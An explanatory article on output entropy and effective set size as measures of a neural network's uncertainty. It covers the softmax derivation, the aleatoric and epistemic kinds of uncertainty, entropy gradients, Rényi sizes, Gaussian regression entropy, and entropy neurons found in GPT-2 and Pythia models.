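# Entropy and set size of a neural network's output as differentiable measures of epistemic uncertainty

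## What output entropy is and the two kinds of uncertainty

Output entropy measures how widely a neural network spreads its probability over the possible answers to a single input. It is zero when one answer gets all the probability and largest when every answer gets an equal share. Any network that outputs probabilities can provide it with almost no extra computation. High entropy sometimes reflects the network's ignorance, because the training data did not contain what it needed. It can also come from the data themselves, when the same input really does go with several answers, and entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

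### From logits to entropy

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of several classes, for instance a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "fox". Its last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 to about 7, 2 and 1, then divides by their sum to give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Many other functions would produce valid probabilities. Cho (2025), in the university lecture note *Machine Learning*, derives softmax as the distribution over the classes that maximises the average logit plus the entropy. The average logit is higher when more probability is on high-scoring classes, and the entropy is higher when the probability is more spread out.

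Training then uses labelled examples to adjust the network's weights and lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss here is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If it shows a fox, the loss is 2.30. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restate the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels given the input. So if seven in ten photographs of a certain blurry kind show a cat, the ideal output for "cat" is 0.7, and a network that output 0.99 would have a higher expected loss.

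A language model does the same over tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. The input is the text so far, the classes are all the tokens that could come next, and the correct label is the token that comes next in the training text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model produces a new distribution at every step, whereas a classifier produces only one per input. An answer of twenty tokens therefore has twenty entropies.

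Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 in his theory of communication. For a distribution $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where a class of probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is one bit. For the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats. The most that three classes allow is log 3, or 1.10.

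Each of those three terms is also the cross-entropy loss for one possible label, weighted by the probability that the network gives to that label. Their sum is therefore the average loss that would follow if the network's own probabilities were true. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) generalizes this by defining uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker should expect from the best available action, given that decision-maker's beliefs. Under this definition, logarithmic loss gives entropy and squared error gives variance. The weakness is that the beliefs may be wrong. If photographs like this one in fact show a cat 30% of the time, a dog 20% and a fox 50%, the true average loss is 1.58 nats, but the output entropy is still 0.80.

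### Effective size

The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture than the entropy itself. This exponential, the effective size, is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. The output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.80 nats and an effective size of $e^{0.80} \approx 2.23$, so it is about as uncertain as a fair choice between slightly more than two answers. Language-model researchers call this quantity perplexity, though they usually compute it from the loss on real text.

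Grendár's *Effective Support Size* motivates the idea with two distributions, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.999, 0.001). Counting the possible outcomes gives 2 for each, although the outcome is almost certain in the second. The exponential of the entropy gives 2 for the first and 1.01 for the second. Grendár requires such a measure to change continuously with the probabilities, run from 1 up to the number of outcomes, ignore impossible outcomes, and multiply for independent variables, so that a fair three-way choice and a fair coin together have size 6. The exponential of the entropy meets these requirements, but so does a family of formulas that differ in how much weight they give to rare outcomes. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the exponential of the entropy gives 2.23, the reciprocal of the summed squared probabilities gives 1.85, and the reciprocal of the largest probability, which is the family's limit, gives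 1.43. Grendár leans towards the exponential of the entropy, and shows that it would be the only measure to qualify if one more requirement were added, about how the sizes of conditional distributions combine. Without that requirement, it is a sensible convention but not the only one.

Entropy can also disagree with the simplest confidence score, the probability of the top class. The top class is more likely in (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) than in (0.5, 0.5, 0), yet the first distribution has higher entropy, 0.80 against 0.69, because it gives some probability to a third class. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "committal" uncertainty, which depends only on the probability of the chosen token, from "distributional" uncertainty, such as entropy, which depends on the shape of the whole output distribution.

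### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as sensor noise or disagreement among annotators about a label, and learning more does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Its causes include limited or biased training data and a mismatch between the data a network learned from and the data it is used on. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

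Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting whether a fair coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A network that has learned from thousands of tosses that the coin is fair outputs (0.5, 0.5). A network whose training data contained no Swahili might well output (0.5, 0.5) for "kichwa". In both cases the entropy is 0.69 nats and the effective size is 2. Any other function of the output probabilities would also return the same value for both cases, because the probabilities are the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

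What separates the cases is how the output would change with more data. Take a coin of unknown bias, and suppose that every probability of heads $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The predicted probability of heads is the average over all these coins,

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is exactly the prediction for a coin that the observer knows to be fair. Averaging has wiped out the difference. Now let ten tosses all land heads. For the coin of unknown bias the prediction moves to 11/12 and its entropy drops to 0.29 nats. For an observer who is certain that the coin is fair, nothing moves. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, makes the same point about aleatoric uncertainty: however long one watches a fair coin, the next toss stays at 50%.

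The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a person can do something other than bet, such as decline to answer, look the word up, or collect more examples of the kind that the network handles badly. A person can look up "kichwa" in a dictionary in a minute, but a thousand more tosses of the fair coin won't help them predict the next one. Someone who must bet right now on heads or tails has no use for the distinction, and Bayesians often defend using a single probability for this reason.

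Uncertainty is aleatoric, or irreducible, only relative to a fixed set of inputs and a fixed class of models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that an observer with full knowledge of a coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that was aleatoric would become epistemic. In machine learning, Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the learner is given one feature of each example but separate cleanly when it is given two.

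*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a sharper objection to the word "reducible". It constructs a case in which a hidden bit determines the answer, no amount of data from the usual source carries information about the bit, and a single observation of a different kind reveals it. The uncertainty is again log 2, and it never shrinks with more training data even though it is not noise. "Kichwa" is a similar case for a network trained only on English, because more English would hardly help. So "more data" in the definition has to mean data of some obtainable kind, not necessarily the kind the network already has.

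Researchers disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is large. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a learner who has ruled out all but two models, each of which predicts a different answer with certainty. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, it is close to zero, since only two are left. A third definition is based on how well the training data support the prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also finds that the literature uses one term for several different mathematical quantities. For judging output entropy, it is enough to define epistemic uncertainty as missing knowledge. When the spread of the output reveals a lack of knowledge is then an empirical question.

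The presumption is that output entropy does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that methods which commit to a single trained model mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, and Grünefeld and colleagues classify the entropy of a single language model as aleatoric. To count as an epistemic measure, output entropy would have to rise where knowledge is missing, and noise in the data would have to be rare enough, or recognisable enough, not to obscure that rise.

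### Three terms for testing the measure

An out-of-distribution input, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes, comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax still assigns the three animals probabilities that sum to 1, because they are the only classes. Such inputs are a natural test for measures of epistemic uncertainty, since the training data did not cover them.

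A network is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes many predictions as a group and guarantees little about any one of them. For example, if the answer is yes to half of a long list of yes-or-no questions, a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every question is perfectly calibrated, even though it has learned nothing about any of them.

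AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When entropy is the score and wrong answers are the positive cases, an AUROC of 100% means every wrong answer has higher entropy than every right one, and 50% is chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so entropy and effective size computed from the same outputs always have the same AUROC.

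### The appeal of a single pass and a gradient

Despite that presumption, one reason to use output entropy is that it takes little computation. It needs only one network and one forward pass, which already produces the required probabilities. The better-founded measures of epistemic uncertainty compare several models, which requires training an ensemble of separate networks or, with less computation, running one network many times with random parts of it switched off. Grünefeld and colleagues say that mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement between plausible models, has no tractable estimator for models on the scale of language models.

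The other reason is that entropy is differentiable. Softmax is a smooth function of the logits and entropy is a smooth function of the probabilities, so the chain rule gives the rate at which entropy changes with any logit, or with any neuron's activation or weight earlier in the network. Researchers can use these rates to find which neurons raise or lower the entropy on a given input, or to train the network to produce higher or lower entropy.

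Counts do not allow this. Cho explains that the number of classification errors is piecewise constant. A tiny change in the weights almost never alters it, so it gives almost no information about how to adjust them. The number of classes above a cut-off, which is the size of the crudest kind of prediction set, has the same defect. With a cut-off of 0.15, the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.69, 0.21, 0.1) both keep two classes, while the effective size rises from 2.23 to 2.26.

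However, a gradient is only as useful as the quantity being differentiated. An optimiser could reduce the entropy on the "kichwa" question to nearly zero by raising one of the two logits, even if the training data contained no Swahili.

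## How entropy depends on the logits, and its gradient

Raising one logit raises the probability of its class and lowers all the others, since the probabilities must still sum to 1. For the softmax function the exact rates are

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[j=i] - p_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=i]$ is 1 if $j$ and $i$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Entropy in turn changes with each probability at the rate $-(\log p_j + 1)$. The chain rule multiplies the two rates and sums over the classes:

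$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\,p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[j=i] - p_i) = -p_i(\log p_i + 1) + p_i \sum_j p_j(\log p_j + 1)$$

The last sum equals $1 - H$, so the ones cancel and leave

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) contains the same derivation. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, describe the result as a "weighted deviation from the mean". The quantity that deviates is the surprisal, $-\log p_i$, which is large for improbable classes. Entropy is the average surprisal, so the gradient for a class is its surprisal minus the average, weighted by its probability. For the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with its entropy of 0.80 nats, the values are:

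| Class | Probability | Surprisal | Surprisal minus entropy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

Raising the cat logit concentrates the distribution further on the most probable class, so entropy falls. Raising the dog or fox logit takes probability from the cat, so entropy rises. "Fox" is more surprising than "dog", but its gradient is slightly smaller because it is half as probable. Raising the cat logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.032 nats, close to the 0.031 predicted from the gradient. The three gradients sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

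Raising a token's logit raises entropy when the token's surprisal is above the entropy, and lowers it when the surprisal is below (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *STARE*). Equivalently, it raises entropy when the token's probability is below one over the effective size, here 1/2.23, or 0.45, and lowers it when the probability is above. Nearly every class has a non-zero gradient, and *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that minimising entropy sharpens the whole distribution rather than only widening the gap between the leading classes.

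The same gradient can be used to calculate how ordinary training changes entropy. One small step on the cross-entropy loss raises the logit of the labelled class $a$ by $\eta(1 - p_a)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a "cat" label lowers the entropy by 0.14$\eta$, a "dog" label raises it by 0.33$\eta$ and a "fox" label raises it by 0.32$\eta$. If the label frequencies match the network's predicted probabilities, these changes average to exactly zero, which Luo and colleagues prove for any distribution. If such photographs actually show a cat 30% of the time, a dog 20% and a fox 50%, the entropy rises by 0.18$\eta$ on average. Labels therefore correct the entropy of an input to the extent that they contradict the network's predictions for it. A network trained without Swahili examples gets no such correction for "kichwa",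 and its entropy there is a by-product of training the shared weights on other inputs.

### Where the gradient vanishes

At the uniform distribution over $K$ classes every surprisal is $\log K$, which is also the entropy, so every gradient is zero. An optimiser that tried to reduce the entropy of the "kichwa" output from exactly (0.5, 0.5) would not move at all until something tipped the balance. For two classes the gradient with respect to the logit of a class with probability $p$ simplifies to

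$$-p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Its magnitude peaks at 0.22, when $p$ is about 0.82, and then shrinks towards zero: 0.045 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.999.

The confident case matters more in practice. Suppose a network sees a photograph of a fox and assigns probability 0.998 to "cat" and 0.001 each to "fox" and a third class. The entropy is 0.016 nats, and its gradient with respect to the fox logit is 0.007. The cross-entropy loss, which uses the label, has a gradient of −0.999 with respect to the same logit, about 145 times as large in magnitude. Such a small entropy gradient makes it hard to reduce the network's certainty by raising its entropy. Lowering the entropy pushes the network slightly further towards "cat", because the entropy gradient contains no information about which class is correct. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, call the loss of gradient at high confidence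 "reward collapse", and observe that the gradient also falls to zero as the probability approaches one over the number of classes.

Ma and colleagues are right that very confident examples contribute little to the gradient with respect to the logits. Chen, Xue and Cai (2019), in *Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation with Maximum Squares Loss*, infer that confident examples dominate when one minimises entropy, but they differentiate two-class entropy with respect to the probability instead of the logit. The magnitude of that derivative is $|\log p - \log(1-p)|$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An optimiser changes weights, which affect the probability through the logit, so the softmax multiplies this derivative by $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.999$, the magnitude is 6.9, the factor is 0.001 and their product is 0.007.

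Part of Chen and colleagues' argument still holds after the correction. Their alternative loss, which uses squared probabilities, has almost the same logit gradient as entropy at $p = 0.6$ but less than a third of entropy's gradient at $p = 0.999$, so it does give relatively more weight to uncertain examples.

The gradient vanishes at high confidence because of the softmax. *Properties of Minimizing Entropy* (2021) instead differentiates with respect to masses, positive numbers that become probabilities when divided by their sum. This gradient is also zero at the uniform distribution, but when one class holds all the mass, it is infinite for each of the empty classes because it lacks the factor $p_i$ that suppresses the gradient with respect to the logits.

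### The Rényi family of sizes

The family of formulas that includes effective size is named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order $\alpha$, the size is

$$N_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

with limits standing in at orders 1 and infinity, where the formula itself is undefined. A low order gives improbable classes more influence and a high order gives them less. All orders agree when the distribution is uniform over some number of classes, and otherwise the size shrinks as the order rises. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the sizes are:

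| Order | What it computes | Size | Related score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of classes with non-zero probability | 3 | Support size |
| 1 | Exponential of the entropy | 2.23 | Entropy, perplexity |
| 2 | One over the sum of squared probabilities | 1.85 | Collision probability |
| Infinity | One over the largest probability | 1.43 | Maximum probability |

The collision probability is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same class, here 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Chen and colleagues' loss is minus half the average collision probability over the pixels of an image. Maximum probability is the most common confidence score for classifiers, and ranking inputs by it is equivalent to ranking them by the Rényi entropy of infinite order, the top of this scale.

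The size of order 0 has no useful gradient. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every class some probability and the size stays at 3 whatever the logits are. Counting only the classes above a cut-off is more informative, but the count needs smoothing to be differentiable.

Entropy ranks (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) as more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0), while maximum probability ranks them the other way. The ranking flips at an order of about 1.5. The gap between orders can be much larger when the vocabulary is large. Suppose a language model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others. The size is 2 at order infinity, 4 at order 2, 447 at order 1 and 50,001 at order 0. Entropy depends heavily on the tail of tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, whereas maximum probability does not depend on how that tail is divided.

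Changing the order doesn't rescue the confidently wrong network. For any order other than 1 and infinity, the gradient of the logarithm of the size is

$$\frac{\partial \log N_\alpha}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(q_i - p_i), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

Here $q$ is the output distribution after raising each probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescaling. At order 2, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) and the gradient is (−0.41, 0.25, 0.16). As one probability approaches 1, the difference between $q$ and $p$ goes to zero. At order infinity the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which equals the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with the network's top class as the label. This gradient also goes to zero as the network becomes certain of its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

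### The length and direction of the last-layer vector

A classifier computes each logit from the activations of its last hidden layer, which form a vector $f$. Every class has a weight vector $w_i$, and leaving aside any constant bias, the logit is the dot product of the two:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\lVert f \rVert$, the feature norm, is the length of the vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between it and the weight vector. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, put this form into the softmax and point out that the feature norm multiplies every logit alike. Dividing every logit by a common number $T$, the temperature, is the standard way to soften or sharpen a softmax output. The feature norm therefore acts as an inverse temperature.

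Its effect on entropy has a simple expression. If one multiplies all logits by a factor $c$, then at $c = 1$

$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -\operatorname{Var}_p(z)$$

where the variance of the logits is taken under the network's own probabilities. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the logits are equal, so a longer vector in the same direction always means lower entropy. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, state the equivalent result for temperature, for a softmax over similarity scores. Pearce and colleagues prove that maximum probability likewise falls as the vector gets shorter.

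The output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a logit variance of 0.49. Doubling the length of the last-layer vector changes the output to (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. Halving the original length instead changes the output to (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) and raises the entropy to 1.02 nats. The vector's direction and the ranking of the classes are the same in all three cases.

Making a vector longer does not always drive the entropy towards zero. Suppose the three weight vectors are equally long and 120 degrees apart, the arrangement that Pearce and colleagues find to be optimal for three classes and that trained networks approximate. A vector exactly halfway between "cat" and "dog" makes an angle of 60 degrees with each and points directly away from "fox". As it gets longer, the output approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the effective size never drops below 2. If the vector is even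 slightly closer to "cat", lengthening it eventually drives the entropy towards zero.

Scaling up the weight vectors has the same effect as scaling up the features. If every weight vector in the last layer doubles in length, the network still predicts the same classes, yet the entropy of the example again falls from 0.80 to 0.35. Two equally accurate networks can thus have very different entropies for the same photograph, and comparing the raw values makes little sense unless both networks are calibrated. Biases change this slightly because they don't grow with the features. If the bias favours "dog" and the features favour "cat", a longer feature vector can at first raise the entropy by cancelling the bias. Pearce and colleagues found that biases in trained networks tend to be small.

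The chain rule also carries the gradient back to the last-layer vector, where it is a weighted sum of the weight vectors:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f} = \sum_i \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}\, w_i$$

Pearce and colleagues give an equivalent formula and trace the limited expressiveness of softmax confidence to this dependence on the weight vectors. With three classes and 64 features, the differences between weight vectors span only two dimensions. A change along any of the other 62 adds the same amount to every logit, so the entropy stays the same. An unfamiliar input could therefore produce activations unlike those in the training data along these 62 dimensions without affecting the entropy. This seriously limits entropy as a measure of missing knowledge.

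### Entropy when the output is a number

In regression the network predicts a quantity, such as a person's height, instead of a class. A common design outputs the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian distribution, and its training loss for a true value $y$ is minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

As in classification, the entropy is the average loss that would follow if the network's own distribution were true. The squared error would then average $\sigma^2$, which makes the second term ½, and the total is

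$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

This differential entropy depends on the variance alone; the mean has dropped out.

The entropy of a continuous prediction can be negative. A probability never exceeds 1, but a density can, because it is probability per unit of length, and the negative logarithm of a number above 1 is negative. A Gaussian has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below 0.24. For example, a height prediction with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres has an entropy of −1.58 nats. In centimetres, the same prediction has a standard deviation of 5 and an entropy of 3.03 nats. Changing the unit added log 100, or 4.61 nats, without changing how certain the network is. An entropy of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a fixed threshold is meaningful only for a stated unit. Entropy differences and rankings don't depend on the unit, as long as all the predictions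 use the same one. The exponential of the entropy is now a width rather than a number of answers. It is the width of the uniform distribution with the same entropy, which in this example is 0.21 metres, or 21 centimetres.

The entropy of a Gaussian output rises by one nat for every unit increase in $\log\sigma$, whether the network is certain or not, so its gradient doesn't vanish as the softmax's can. But this entropy depends only on the variance, and the loss determines what the variance means. At any given input, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error on the training data there. If the noise has a variance of 9 and the predicted mean is off by 4, the best variance is 9 + 16 = 25. The learned variance can therefore include some of the network's own error, but only where there are training data.

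In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) argue that a network that outputs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian models the uncertainty in the data but not its own epistemic uncertainty. In one test, they use $y = x^3$ plus Gaussian noise of constant size, with training inputs between −4 and 4 and test inputs between −6 and 6. A network that learned the noise perfectly would have the same entropy everywhere in the training range. At $x = 6$ no training example constrains the variance, so the entropy there depends on how the network extrapolates. To obtain a separate epistemic term, they train the network to output four numbers that describe a distribution over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The epistemic term is the expected noise variance divided by a learned count of "virtual observations", which a single Gaussian does not have.

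## How a language model sets its output entropy: entropy neurons

In the last layer of many language models, a few neurons act much like a temperature, changing the output entropy while barely affecting the ranking of the tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) named them entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which looked for neurons that recur across existing replications of GPT-2 trained from five random seeds. Katz and Belinkov had noticed the same kind of neuron a year earlier but hadn't linked it to entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) then worked out how these neurons produce the effect in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

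### From the residual vector to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual vector, for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions. A neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the residual vector and adds its fixed output vector multiplied by that number. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, the residual vector has 768 entries.

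Two steps turn the final residual vector $x$ into logits. The first is a normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The normalised vector has practically the same length whatever the length of $x$. Many newer models skip the subtraction, which makes no difference here. The second step multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of one row with the normalised vector.

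In a classifier without this normalisation, a longer last-layer vector means lower entropy. With it, entropy depends on how much of the vector's length lies in directions that the unembedding matrix turns into differences between logits, not on the overall length.

Moving the residual vector in some directions barely changes any logit. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds these directions by listing perpendicular directions in order of how strongly the matrix stretches a vector along each one. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that the stretching factors drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. The last dozen or so directions form the effective null space. This is surprising, because a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 50,257 has ample room to use every direction. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during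 training, may be one cause. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with dropout had smaller stretching factors, especially for the last ten or so directions.

### Raising entropy without changing the answer

Suppose the residual vector has length 4, all of it in directions that affect the logits, and the logits are (4, 2, 0). An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 3 inside the null space. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the total length becomes 5. Normalisation brings the whole vector back to its standard length, which shrinks the part that affects the logits to 4/5 of its earlier size and so multiplies every logit by 0.8.

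| Neuron | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | (4, 2, 0) | (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| Active | (3.2, 1.6, 0) | (0.80, 0.16, 0.03) | 0.58 | 1.79 |

The logits have moved closer together and the entropy has risen, but the top token is the same. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.25 would have had the same effect.

The neuron raises the loss slightly if the top token is correct, from 0.14 to 0.22 nats, but lowers it much more if the third token is correct, from 4.14 to 3.42. If the original probabilities are accurate, the neuron raises the average loss by 0.015 nats. If the model was overconfident and the three tokens are actually correct 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the neuron lowers the average loss by 0.086 nats.

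Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-2 Small and call it hedging. Neuron 2378 in the last layer slightly increases the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where the model is confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

### Finding the neurons and testing the mechanism

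The search began with two properties of a neuron's output vector. It had to be long, and it had to add nearly the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores. Training penalises large weights, so a long output vector that did nothing useful should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that such neurons must matter in some way other than by changing particular logits. They then computed the share of each output vector $w$ that lies in the null space,

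$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the null-space directions. They took the last 12 directions for GPT-2 Small and the last 40, about 1%, for LLaMA2 7B, a model from 2023. A share of 1 means that the vector lies entirely in the null space. A random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a share of about 0.12, whereas the output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost wholly inside it.

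They tested whether the effect runs through the normalisation by using mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text. They ablated once with the normalisation free to compute a new divisor and once with the divisor frozen at its original value. In the example above, assuming an average activation of zero, ablating the neuron with a free divisor would return the logits to (4, 2, 0). With a frozen divisor, the logits would stay at (3.2, 1.6, 0), because the part that the ablation removed does not affect the output of the unembedding matrix.

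The measurements on GPT-2 Small covered 25,600 tokens of web text, six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons. Freezing the normalisation divisor did not significantly alter the random neurons' effect on the loss, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, so the mechanism is well established in those models. It accounted for only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so it is only part of the explanation there.

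Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide a separate test of whether entropy neurons work by changing the divisor in normalisation. If they do, they should have no effect once the divisor is fixed. The researchers replaced each normalisation in GPT-2 with division by a constant, one at a time, retraining the model briefly after each replacement. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss of the original model but did not change the loss of the model without normalisation.

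The average entropy also fell, from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues consider this increase in overconfidence too large to come from the entropy neurons alone, and suspect that other parts of the network also estimate uncertainty less well without normalisation.

### Repeated text

When a passage repeats earlier text, the next token is often easy to predict. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues used repeated text to study when entropy neurons become active. They took 100 tokens of web text, repeated them, and fed the 200 tokens to GPT-2 Small.

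Loss and entropy both dropped sharply in the second half, as expected. But the activation of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, and neuron 2378 became much more active. Capping its activation at its first-half average reduced entropy in the second half by up to a further 70%. So the model was very confident during the repetition, but would have been even more confident without this neuron's increased activation.

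They traced the activation back to the induction heads. They effectively turned off the three strongest heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, which brought neuron 2378 close to its activation in the first half. They also tried replacing each head's output with its average over the repeated half, which removes the information about which token to copy but keeps whatever is common to all repetition. For the strongest head, this lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8, while turning the head off lowered it to about 4. The neuron thus seems to respond mostly to repetition itself, and much less to which token comes next.

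The same effect is weaker in real text. In 1,000 passages with a repeated sequence of six tokens, capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, 2870, is strongly active only in the first few tokens of a repetition, where copying is more likely to be wrong. For example, after "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may be followed by a different name.

### Token frequency neurons

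Other neurons besides entropy neurons also regulate confidence. A model that has no information about the context can still predict fairly well by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. These frequencies make up the unigram distribution. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that the output tends to be closer to the unigram distribution when its entropy is higher.

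They also found neurons that move the output along this line. A token frequency neuron changes each logit in proportion to the token's log frequency. If "the" is a thousand times as common as "otter", their log frequencies differ by 6.9. A neuron that adds a tenth of each token's log frequency to its logit doubles the odds of "the" against "otter". Unlike a rescaling of the logits, this can change which token is most likely.

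The researchers ran another double ablation, this time holding fixed the component of the logits along the log frequencies instead of holding the divisor fixed. This removed a substantial part of the effect that some last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M have on the loss. They found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, though in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a larger influence on the distance to the unigram distribution.

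The best-studied example is neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. Higher activation moves the output towards the unigram distribution but, unexpectedly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so moving towards the unigram distribution means lowering their probability. The neuron raises entropy on ordinary text. On repeated text, however, capping its activation increased entropy, so it had been making the model more confident there.

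### Newer models and further training

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in more models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They found neurons that affect the logits evenly and whose output vectors have a large share in the null space, but in Llama-3-8B these vectors were shorter than those of other neurons. An unusually long output vector, one of the two original criteria, is therefore not a property of all entropy neurons.

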